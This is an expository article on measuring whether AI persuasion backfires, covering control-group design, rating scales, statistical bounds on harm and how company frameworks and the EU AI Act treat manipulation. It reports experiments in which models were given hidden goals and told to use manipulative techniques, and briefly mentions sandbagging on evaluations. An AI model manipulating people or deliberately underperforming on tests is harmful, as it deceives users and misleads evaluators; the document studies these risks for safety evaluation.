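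Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured process harm by counting how often a model used manipulative techniques, and outcome harm by comparing changes in belief and behaviour with those in a control group. In their experiments with 10,101 people, the frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict their success, so neither measure can replace the other. Because they could not ethically cause participants serious harm, they used small changes as a stand-in for it.

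Backfire complicates the distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Suppose a chatbot lies about a vaccine's risks, and the person sees through the lie and books an appointment. The lie was a process harm, but the outcome was good. If a truthful chatbot recommends the vaccine and puts someone off getting it, the outcome is bad even though there was no manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly leave aside when rational persuasion causes harm. A health service therefore can't rely on a manipulation test to find out whether its honest advice backfires.

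### Why a negative score is not reassuring

Suppose a developer instructs a model to argue for a policy, and support falls by 4 points. The model could still be harmful, because an opponent of the policy could use the same conversations to reduce support, and someone who wants division might find them useful too. The developer also can't conclude that the model is unable to persuade people, since it might succeed if told to argue against the policy, which the developer hasn't tried.

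The score also depends on how hard the tester tried to get a good performance. A model may do badly because it refused some requests, had poor instructions, or was *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). A determined operator can rewrite the instructions or train the model further. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models therefore requires signatories to put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as the relevant misusers could. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

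A single negative score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. If a model has no effect on any of 40 topics, about one topic will show a statistically significant backfire by chance, because 2.5% of 95% confidence intervals lie entirely below the true value. The tester should repeat the tests that gave negative results with new participants. If the threat model includes someone who wants persuasion to backfire, the tester also needs to give the model that goal, with an ethics committee's approval.

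Recording negative scores as zero hides possible backfires and raises a model's average. Some testers may do this because they think a model cannot be less than unpersuasive. Suppose a model's effects on five topics are +6, +3, 0, −4 and −5. The average is 0, but it becomes +1.8 if the negative scores are set to zero. A second model with the same first three scores and no effect on the last two topics would then look identical to the first.

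The change also makes a useless model look persuasive. The *standard error* (SE) of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. If the true effect is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution, replacing negative estimates with zero produces an average of

SE / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × SE.

With a standard error of 2 points, a model with no effect scores about +0.8. Dropping the minus signs instead would increase this error to about +1.6.

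When the threat is a campaigner, one could reasonably argue for ignoring losses, because a campaigner who notices that a model loses votes on some topic will stop using it there, and the loss will be small in practice. But a tester can imitate that decision without distorting the scores, by choosing the promising topics with one set of participants and measuring the effects with another. Chance errors from the first set then don't carry over to the second, so a model with no real effect averages about zero on the chosen topics. The results should still include the original negative scores, for readers worried about a different operator.

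### What company frameworks and EU rules cover

Google, OpenAI and the EU have all identified manipulation by AI as a possible severe or systemic risk, but none of their definitions mentions backfire or backlash. The definitions include slightly more about duration.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 2026, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. The definition doesn't specify a direction, so a model that reliably drove people away from whatever it argued for could qualify. The change must happen "over the course of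 interactions with the model", but it need not last afterwards. The test procedure that Google DeepMind (2026) published with its experiments also lists no follow-up after the debrief.

Google calls the level exploratory and advises against costly security measures for models that reach it, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. It also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which leaves out a health chatbot that accidentally puts people off a vaccine.

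OpenAI used to track persuasion as a severe risk. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its framework for handling such risks, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the highest threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to take action. This threshold measured success at convincing people, so a model that reliably repelled them would have scored low.

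OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the tracked categories. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI held that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. The last criterion concerns the timing of harm in general, not how long a change of opinion lasts. A slow loss of public trust could do a great deal of damage and still not meet it if the damage could eventually be repaired.

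OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but thought OpenAI still had its own responsibility.

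Harmful manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's policies in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI sets out three tiers of risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. This makes sense for influence campaigns, which depend on networks of accounts that a laboratory test leaves out. But monitoring can't show whether a campaign changed anyone's opinion, or in which direction, without a comparable group of people who never saw it.

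Researchers can also test models already on the market. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory assess five risks, including persuasion and manipulation. They test how far newly released models from several companies can shift the opinions of other models.

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulation outright. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

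- Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

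A plausible causal link must also connect the techniques, the behaviour and the harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate.

The third condition requires comparing what people decided with what they would have decided otherwise, as a controlled experiment does. The wording doesn't restrict the direction of the change, so a deceptive message that drove people to the opposite choice could fall under the ban if the harm was significant. An honest message that backfired would not, because it uses none of the banned techniques. Lost trust in the sender would matter only if it led to a harmful decision. Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, could apply to some companion services, but it also requires significant harm. Neither provision specifies how long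 the distortion must last.

The EU kept this wording when it amended the Act in July 2026, as shown by the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments added two bans on certain sexual images and abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The manipulation ban has been enforceable since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that authorities had not yet announced any action under Article 5.

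According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it must always assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The AI Office's text defines this risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That would cover someone using AI to divide a country, but not a health chatbot that backfires by accident, because the chatbot's distortion isn't strategic. The definition sets no minimum duration, although a general list of features that contribute to systemic risk includes persistent changes that are difficult to reverse.

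The code still leaves room for testing backfire. For each risk they identify, companies must write scenarios of how it could come about, much like threat models. One scenario could involve an operator who wants opponents of a policy to harden their views. Companies must also look beyond the four named risks for risks to public health, which could include a widely used chatbot that discourages vaccination.

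## Choosing the comparison group and the scale

Whether a test can detect hardened opponents or discouraged patients depends largely on what the comparison group does while everyone else talks to the AI, and on how the researcher turns answers into scores. Poor choices can hide a real backfire or make one appear where none occurred.

### What the comparison group does

Suppose people hear a model argue for letting 16-year-olds vote, and their agreement then averages 54 out of 100. The table compares this group with four others, also randomly assigned. All the data are invented.

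| What the comparison group did | Its average | Difference for the AI | What a negative difference would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | +4 | Something about the conversation with the AI pushed people away |
| Chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject | 51 | +3 | The attempt to persuade pushed people away |
| Read a written case for votes at 16 | 58 | −4 | The AI persuaded people less than the text did |
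| Talked to a human arguing for votes at 16 | 60 | −6 | The AI persuaded people less than the human did |

The AI's performance is identical in all four rows, and it moved people towards its position.

A comparison group that has no conversation makes sense for a campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, because the voters it doesn't contact won't have one either. But a negative result could then come from the argument or just from irritation at typing to a machine for ten minutes. A comparison group that chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic would feel that irritation too.

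The unrelated topic can have its own effects. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested how AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They randomly assigned control participants one of three topics (cats versus dogs, firefighters, or experiences with the American medical system) so that the result wouldn't depend on a single arbitrary choice. The medical topic seems the riskiest, since someone who believes a conspiracy theory about vaccines could spend the chat rehearsing it. With only 58 to 75 people per topic, the study could detect only large differences between topics.

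A persuasive text or a human persuader is a more demanding comparison than a group that receives no persuasion. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points.

An AI that does no better than a skilled human persuader can still have a large effect. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write short messages and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, as human debaters did. The difference between its effect and that of specially coached elite debaters was then 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). But those debaters had moved opinion 9.7 percentage points more than an unrelated chat did, so the slowed AI was still a strong persuader.

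Adding a neutral control group to such a study makes the result interpretable, because

AI versus neutral control = AI versus text + text versus neutral control.

In the table, that is −4 + 7 = +3, with the unrelated chat as the neutral control. If the text had moved people by only 2 points, the same −4 would have meant a backfire of 2 points.

Borrowing a human benchmark from an earlier study is risky. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le planned to show some participants a video of a human arguing against a higher minimum wage. A technical fault displayed a blank page instead, so they moved those participants into the control group and took the human effect from a previous experiment. The video had moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points in that experiment, but the estimate fell to 5.9 points when they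 reweighted it to match their new participants.

### Regression to the mean

Some people who rate a policy at 70 usually rate it there, but others are usually nearer 60 and were in a generous mood or nudged the slider too far. When researchers ask again, those accidents mostly don't recur, so the group's average falls even if nobody has been persuaded. This is called regression to the mean.

The size of the fall depends on *retest reliability*, the correlation between two sets of answers from the same people when nothing has changed their views. If scores are equally spread out both times,

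expected second score = average + reliability × (first score − average).

With an average of 50 and a reliability of 0.8, people who first score 70 should score 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 the next time. This 4-point drop looks like a backfire if an AI argued for the policy in between, and like a success if it argued against it. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* explains that the shift toward the average is larger for more extreme scores and less reliable measures. People who start at 90 should fall to 82, and with a reliability of 0.6, those who start at 70 should fall to 62.

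A test in which the AI always argues against people's existing views will exaggerate persuasion, and one in which it always argues for those views will tend to show backfire. Medical researchers face the same problem. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* describes a hypothetical trial of 50 patients whose quality of life does not change, so only measurement error moves their scores. Without a control group, a doctor could still conclude that the treatment had helped the patients who started with the lowest scores.

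A control group corrects for regression to the mean if its starting scores match those of the treatment group, because both groups then drift by the same amount. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) chose which way the chatbot pushed based on each participant's starting score, but their control items started near the middle of the scale, where scores regress little. They report that a separate analysis ruled out regression as an explanation.

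Costello and colleagues included only people who rated their conspiracy belief at 50 or higher, so regression to the mean could have lowered later ratings. Belief in the control group fell by just 1.4 points, probably because participants had chosen the theory themselves, so most believed it fairly strongly and the cut-off removed only 126 of the 1,167 people still in the study at that stage. The fall could be much larger in a test that recruited only the most committed tenth of believers.

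*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, written for pain trials, suggests measuring people more than once before treatment and randomizing them within groups that have similar starting scores. Both methods also suit persuasion tests. Averaging two starting measurements raises reliability from 0.8 to about 0.89, so people who average 70 should fall to about 68 instead of 66 when measured again.

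### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

The choice of comparison group and scale strongly affects how to interpret a March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, participants judged proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. Everyone gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

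The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative techniques to achieve it.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was not supposed to deceive people or invent facts.
- **Information cards:** participants turned over cards and did not talk to an AI.

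The cards also supported one side. In the health experiments, for example, a participant saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three unfavourable reviews of the other, all supposedly from a focus group. Afterwards, everyone answered the original question again and could take small actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues scored the answers in two ways, depending on where people started. If someone started on the opposite side from the model or cards, crossing the midpoint of 50 counted as a *flip*. If they started on the same side, or exactly at 50, moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale counted as a *strengthen*. For example, someone who started at 60, with a model arguing upwards, had to reach 80 to count as a strengthen. The percentages below come from the published counts.

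| Subject | Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the model beat the cards on both measures, with or without instructions to manipulate. In health, it did worse than the cards without those instructions. Preferences strengthened in 300 of the 600 people who talked to it, compared with 315 of the 546 who read the cards. The researchers express this as an *odds ratio*, which divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other. The odds ratio here is (300/300) ÷ (315/231), or 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.93. Fewer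 people also flipped after talking to the model, but that difference could be due to chance.

In health, the model did worse than the persuasive cards, but this doesn't establish a backfire. Under non-explicit steering, the model strengthened preferences in 50% of people in health and 42% in finance. Compared with the cards, however, finance looks like its greatest success and health like a failure, because the cards worked on 58% of people in health and only 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

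The model did worse than nothing only if more than half of people would have strengthened their preference without any persuasion. The study didn't measure that share, but it was probably lower, because only 17% of people in the finance experiments strengthened their preference even after reading one-sided cards. However, people may hold a preference between two unfamiliar supplements more loosely than one between investments.

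The model seems to have been a poor health adviser. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in the non-explicit condition rated its knowledge at 2.8 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made it less engaging. Even so, about 10% of people gave up some of their bonus to try a supplement, both among those who talked to this version of the model and among those who read the cards. They were offered a trial of the supplement they had chosen, so it is hard to tell from this figure which direction they moved in.

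The researchers used a second language model to count manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of the first model's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. In an exploratory analysis, appeals to fear and guilt correlated negatively with success, while some other techniques correlated positively.

These correlations compare people who all talked to the AI, so they could mean only that fear and guilt persuade less than other approaches, not that they backfire. The model may also have used fear after stubborn participants rejected its gentler arguments. Eight techniques and four outcomes give 32 possible correlations, of which one or two would look significant by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this. The judge was also unreliable on difficult examples, agreeing with human labels only 57% of the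 time. A better test would randomly instruct the model to use or avoid appeals to fear, and include a neutral control group.

### What yes-or-no scores leave out

Even with a neutral control group, counting flips can miss a large backfire. Imagine two groups of 100 opponents who all start at 30, with a model arguing upwards. In each group, 20 people rise to 60. The other 80 stay at 30 in group A but fall to 15 in group B. The average changes are

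group A: (20 × 30 + 80 × 0) / 100 = +6

group B: (20 × 30 − 80 × 15) / 100 = −6.

Both groups have a flip rate of 20%, so the odds ratio between them is 1. If similar people in a control group stayed at 30, the influence attempt backfired by an average of 6 points in group B, which the flip rate does not show.

The strengthening measure has the same weakness. A supporter who starts at 60 is counted as not strengthening whether they finish at 79, 60 or 10. The petition measure counts only signatures that match the model's goal, so a participant who signs the opposing petition counts the same as someone who signs nothing.

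People also cross the midpoint without any persuasion. If scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.8, about 39% of people who first score 55 would score below 50 when measured again, as would about 14% of those who first score 70. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many people start near the middle, and it means little without a comparison group.

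Hackenburg and colleagues reported a similar figure in 2026. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. These percentages don't measure whether the remaining opponents softened or hardened their views, so the study's average scores are needed too.

*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* recommends using the full range of responses for the main analysis and using categories only when the threshold itself matters. It matters in an election, because a candidate gains nothing from a voter who becomes slightly less hostile but still votes for the other side. Even then, the researcher should count both the supporters who are lost and the opponents who are won over.

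### Running out of room on the scale

A full scale can also hide a backfire at its ends. Someone who starts at 4 can record a fall of at most 4 points, however much their opposition hardens. This is a *floor effect*, and the same limit at the top is a *ceiling effect*. If half of a group starts at 5 and half at 25, and everyone's opposition hardens by the equivalent of 10 points, the recorded average fall is only 7.5 points.

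Ceilings can also affect comparisons between persuaders. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over humans was 8.7 percentage points among people whose starting opinions were a quarter of the way up the range, and 3.7 points among those three quarters of the way up. The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to change.

The strongest opponents of a policy have the least room on the scale to show backfire, even though they are often the people testers most expect to harden their views. The same applies to strong believers when the AI argues against a belief. In the conspiracy study, a participant who was 100% certain of a theory could not become more certain. Testers can partly get around this by adding questions that even strong opponents might answer differently after a conversation, such as whether they would donate to a campaign against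 the policy.

### The same benchmark on two scales

Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people and published results on both a five-point scale and a binary one. The models argued about a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. Participants answered on the five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but for the main results the researchers coded any agreement as 1 and everything else as 0. On this binary scale, conversations with AI raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points in the first experiment, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate.

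Under the yes-or-no recoding, an opponent who moves from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" scores 0 both before and after. The second experiment is therefore more relevant to backfire, because the models always argued against the participant's starting view. On the full five-point scale, the average moved towards the model's position in all 16 combinations of model, issue and direction, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The effects ranged from 0.17 points (Grok 4 arguing against the immigration policy) to 0.96 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 arguing for it). The full scale therefore shows no average backfire that the yes-or-no recoding had missed, although some individuals may have hardened their views.

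The two scales do rank the models differently, and a little arithmetic shows how. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 5,

average = 1 + share answering 2 or more + share answering 3 or more + share answering 4 or more + share answering 5.

An effect on the average is therefore the sum of four effects on shares. The yes-or-no result is only one of these, the effect on the share answering 4 or more. Among opponents of the higher minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this share by 20.1 pp and GPT-5 by 17.5 pp. But GPT-5 had the larger effect on the full scale, 0.52 points compared with 0.41 for Claude. The effects on the other three shares must have added about 0.21 points for Claude and 0.35 for GPT-5.

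More of the opponents Claude failed to win over may have hardened to "strongly disagree", or GPT-5 may have softened more opponents without winning their support. Chance could also account for the difference, since the confidence intervals for the two full-scale effects overlap heavily (0.20 to 0.61 and 0.32 to 0.72). Publishing the share who gave each of the five answers would help distinguish these explanations.

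The scale also affects the comparison between two sets of instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall advantage from telling models to persuade with information. On the yes-or-no measure, the information instructions did slightly better than plain ones on the minimum wage and slightly worse on immigration, in both experiments. On the full scale, they did slightly better on both issues in both experiments. The differences are mostly small, so they don't overturn the conclusion, but the case for plain instructions is weaker on the full scale than on the yes-or-no measure.

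### Recommended choices

For most tests, the main comparison should be with a neutral group that chats with an AI about an unrelated subject, preferably one of several. A group that gets no conversation is worth adding if the decision is whether to contact people at all. If the tester also wants to know whether the AI is more persuasive than a leaflet or a human, that comparison should be added without replacing the neutral group. In the DeepMind health experiments, a neutral group could have shown whether the model put people off or just persuaded them less than good cards did.

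Adding the unrelated-chat group reduces precision, but not by much. Suppose a tester has 3,000 participants, opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and reliability is 0.8. If the tester assigns 1,200 people to the AI, 1,200 to an unrelated chat and 600 to a written text, and adjusts for first ratings, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.2 points for the difference between the AI and the chat, and ±1.5 for the difference between the AI and the text. Splitting everyone between the AI and the text would narrow the second interval to about ±1.1, but if the AI did worse than the text, the tester could no longer tell whether it had persuaded people less or pushed them the other way.

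Before assigning anyone, the tester should measure opinion with several questions, ideally on two occasions, and group people with similar scores. Within each group, the tester should then randomly choose who talks to the persuader and which side it takes. If the AI has to argue against each person's view, the tester should use the same rule to record which direction it would have argued with each control participant, and score their drift the same way.

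The main result should be the average on the full scale. The tester should also publish how many people in each group started and finished in each part of the scale, including the very ends, and how many crossed any important threshold in each direction.

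## Finding backfire hidden inside a positive average

Ratings taken before and after a conversation cannot show which participants it backfired on. Individual backfire depends on the rating the same person would have given without the attempt, which no study can observe in someone who had the conversation. Suppose a participant's rating of a policy falls from 60 to 52 after a conversation arguing for it. That rating might have dropped to 48 after a chat about travel, in which case the argument raised it by 4 points.

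### Why counting falling scores goes wrong

Suppose a conversation raises everyone's true opinion by exactly 5 points, so nobody backfires. Each rating also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The change between two ratings contains both errors, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the share of people whose score falls is

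P(Z < −5 / 14.1) ≈ 36%,

where Z is a normally distributed number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who counted falling scores would report that more than a third of people backfired, when the true figure is zero.

Ignoring small falls doesn't solve the problem, since about 14% of people would still fall by 10 points or more. In a control group whose opinions don't change, 50% would fall, and 24% would fall by 10 points or more. Similarly, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found more apparent backfires among people who read no correction. Averaging four questions with independent errors would cut the share who fall from 36% to 24%, but no realistic questionnaire would bring it to zero.

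The ends of the scale can also produce false backfires. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a model argued for one of two candidates in elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Among Canadian supporters of Mark Carney who had said they were 100% likely to vote, the stated likelihood fell by 1.23 points after a pro-Carney conversation (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 2.29). But these people started at the top of the scale, so their answers could only stay the same or fall.

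Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In the US experiment, Donald Trump supporters who started at 100% ended 0.80 points higher after a pro-Trump conversation than after a pro-Harris one. The equivalent difference among Kamala Harris supporters was 0.53 points. Both groups could only stay at 100% or fall, and they fell less when the model supported their own candidate.

### Bounds on the share turned against a position

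Nobody can count the people for whom the persuasion backfired, but the two groups' results limit how many there can be. Suppose 40% of the control group supports a policy, compared with 50% of the group that talked to the AI. The conversation won over some people and may have turned others against the policy, but the share won over must exceed the share lost by 10 percentage points.

Anyone the AI turned against the policy would have been among the 40% who support it without persuasion, so the losses are somewhere between zero and 40% of people. At one extreme, the AI won over 10% of people and lost nobody. At the other, it lost all of the original supporters and won over 50% of people, drawn from the 60% who would not otherwise have supported the policy. In both cases, support is 40% without persuasion and 50% with it, so a larger sample can't distinguish them.

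Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how to find the narrowest range that the data allow. The underlying mathematics, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, is much older, and economists such as Fan and Park had already used bounds to study how treatment effects vary. Kallus applies them separately to people with different characteristics. If p₀ is the share of a given type of person who support the policy in the control group, and p₁ the share in the treated group, then

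smallest possible share harmed = average of max(0, p₀ − p₁)

largest possible share harmed = average of min(p₀, 1 − p₁),

where the averages run over all types of people. This is why opinions recorded before the conversation are so useful. In the invented example below, half the sample started in favour of the policy and half against it.

| | Control group | After the AI, case A | After the AI, case B |
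|---|---|---|---|
| Support among those who started in favour | 76% | 80% | 70% |
| Support among those who started against | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| Support overall | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of everyone turned against the policy | – | 0–12% | 3–17% |

In case A, only 20% of the people who started in favour end up not supporting the policy, so the AI can't have turned more than 20% of them against it. Of those who started against it, only 4% would have come round on their own, so the AI can't have prevented more than 4% from doing so. Averaging the two groups gives an upper limit of 12% for the whole sample, far below the original 40%. In case B, support fell by 6 points among people who started in favour, who make up half the sample, so the AI must have turned at least 3% of the whole sample against the policy, even though its overall effect was +10.

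Kallus found an example of this in an experiment on French job seekers, which compared standard benefits with counselling from a public or a private provider. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without background information about the job seekers, the range for the share harmed by the switch started at zero. With that information, even the lower end of the confidence interval was above zero, so some people who stayed unemployed with public counselling would have found work with private counselling.

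When a sample is split into many small groups, support will fall in some of them by chance, and adding up only the falls makes harm appear where there is none. To avoid this, Kallus fits a statistical model to one part of the sample to predict which people the treatment harms, then uses the rest to estimate the average harm among similar people. If the model predicts badly, the estimated minimum tends to be too low, which is safer than overestimating it.

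The bounds are much less informative on a 0 to 100 scale. Suppose both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25, and the AI raises the average from 50 to 57. Kallus's general formula then puts the upper limit on the share of people who moved backwards at 89%. Reaching that limit would require about 11% of people to jump from the lower half of the scale to the upper half while everyone else dropped slightly. This is far-fetched, but *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) warns that a positive average could come entirely from huge effects on a few people. Adjusting for people's first ratings lowers the limit only to 82% when those ratings correlate at 0.8 with the second ones. A yes-or-no question is a poor main outcome, but it is worth including because it gives more informative bounds.

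### Comparing the spread and the lowest scores

The full scale is more useful for comparing the two groups' distributions. If a conversation lowers nobody's score, the treated group's scores should be at least as high as the control group's at every percentile, apart from chance differences. So if 10% of the control group score below 20 and 14% of the treated group do, the conversation must have pushed at least 4% of people below 20. This conclusion holds only if people were randomly assigned and the conversation didn't make them answer more erratically.

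The treated group can have higher scores at every percentile even if some people's scores fell, because others may have risen past them. Reading the gap at the 10th percentile as the effect on the most hostile tenth requires assuming *rank preservation*, meaning that the conversation leaves everyone in the same order. That assumption is hard to believe, because a persuasive conversation may win over one firm opponent and annoy another.

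Some statistical tests estimate how many individuals a treatment affected without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. They measure how unusual the observed results are compared with those that other random assignments could have produced. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) applies this approach to data on benzene and chromosome damage. It concludes with 90% confidence that the largest individual effect was at least 14.23 and the 15th largest at least 1.09, so at least 15 people were affected.

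The same reasoning with the signs reversed could show that an AI pushed at least 15 participants away from its position. Comparing averages would rarely reveal these participants if most people moved towards that position. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests that use the ranking of scores to address questions such as what proportion of people a treatment harms.

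A wider spread is another warning sign. If everyone moves by the same amount, the spread of scores stays the same, so a different spread means that people reacted differently. The relationship is

variance if treated = variance if untreated + variance of effects + 2 × covariance of untreated score and effect.

Suppose control scores have a standard deviation of 25 and individual effects have a standard deviation of 15. If effects are unrelated to where people would otherwise have ended up, the treated group's standard deviation rises to about 29. But if opponents tend to move further than supporters, with a correlation of −0.3, it stays at exactly 25. The two groups can therefore have the same spread even when people react differently.

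Comparing the spread of *changes* in the treated and control groups helps show how much individual effects vary, because a person's random drift between ratings probably has little to do with how they respond to an argument. If changes have a standard deviation of 14 in the control group and 18 in the treated group, the standard deviation of individual effects is √(18² − 14²), or about 11.3. If those effects are normally distributed with an average of +7, the argument would have backfired on about 27% of people.

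That estimate depends mostly on the assumed normal distribution, though. If 28% of people moved 25 points towards the position and the rest didn't move at all, the average and the spread would be the same, but the attempt would have backfired on nobody. A tester can report the spread as evidence that reactions varied, but shouldn't turn it into a backfire rate without showing how that rate changes with the assumed distribution.

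### Subgroups chosen in advance

A subgroup analysis asks whether the average effect falls below zero among people who share some characteristic. It can't identify individuals who backfired, but it tells a tester whom the AI should perhaps leave alone. Four characteristics are good candidates:

- the strength of people's prior view, since strong opponents have the most to defend
- party, since an argument may sound as if it comes from the other side
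- trust in AI, since people who distrust chatbots may take their support for a policy as a bad sign
- *trait reactance*, a person's general tendency to resist being told what to do

The tester should measure all of these before the conversation, because the conversation could change trust or party feeling, and then compare treated people in each subgroup with control participants in the same subgroup. Registering the list publicly in advance prevents the tester from searching through dozens of characteristics for one that shows a backfire. Even if an AI has no effect on anyone, a researcher who tests ten separate subgroups has a 22% chance of finding a statistically significant backfire in at least one.

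In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) registered six such characteristics in an experiment with 1,523 Americans. For each of four policy topics, participants talked to a model for three minutes or had no conversation, then chose to support or oppose a proposal. Some models were told to argue for the liberal or conservative side, some discussed the topic without being told to take a side, and one presented both sides.

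Trust in AI, familiarity with it, its perceived neutrality, political interest and news consumption made no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, but party did. People moved less when the model argued against their own party than when it supported their party (odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.83). The researchers had predicted no difference, and the effect in their pilot was in the opposite direction, so they want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

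A subgroup can also move less than another without backfiring. Suppose the AI doubled the odds of agreement among people whose party it supported. A ratio of 0.51 would then mean almost no effect on the others, because 2 × 0.51 is about 1. If the AI had multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the same ratio would mean a backfire, because 1.5 × 0.51 is about 0.77. Testers should therefore report the effect in each subgroup, with its confidence interval, as well as the difference between subgroups.

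### Subgroups found by an algorithm

The people on whom persuasion backfires may share a combination of traits that nobody thought to preregister, such as being older, distrustful of AI and already well informed. A *causal forest* searches for such combinations by building many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits people by their characteristics to find groups with different treatment effects, and the forest averages the trees' estimates of the effect for each person.

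The algorithm always ranks some people as the most likely to react against the message, even if everyone reacts identically, so its predictions need checking on people whose data weren't used to fit it. A tester could fit the forest to half the sample and use it to pick out the tenth of the other half with the lowest predicted effects. The average difference between treated and control participants in that tenth is then an unbiased estimate of the effect on that group. If the estimate is clearly below zero, the message backfired on average in that group. If it is positive, the test found no such group, though a smaller one may still exist.

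*The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalised AI messages about distant policy risks, shows how few apparent differences between subgroups may hold up. In its registered causal forests, the messages appeared to have a smaller effect on older people's attitudes (p = 0.039), but the p-value rose to 0.913 after correction for the number of comparisons. Only one difference survived: the messages had a weaker effect on how close the risk felt to people who already knew the subject well.

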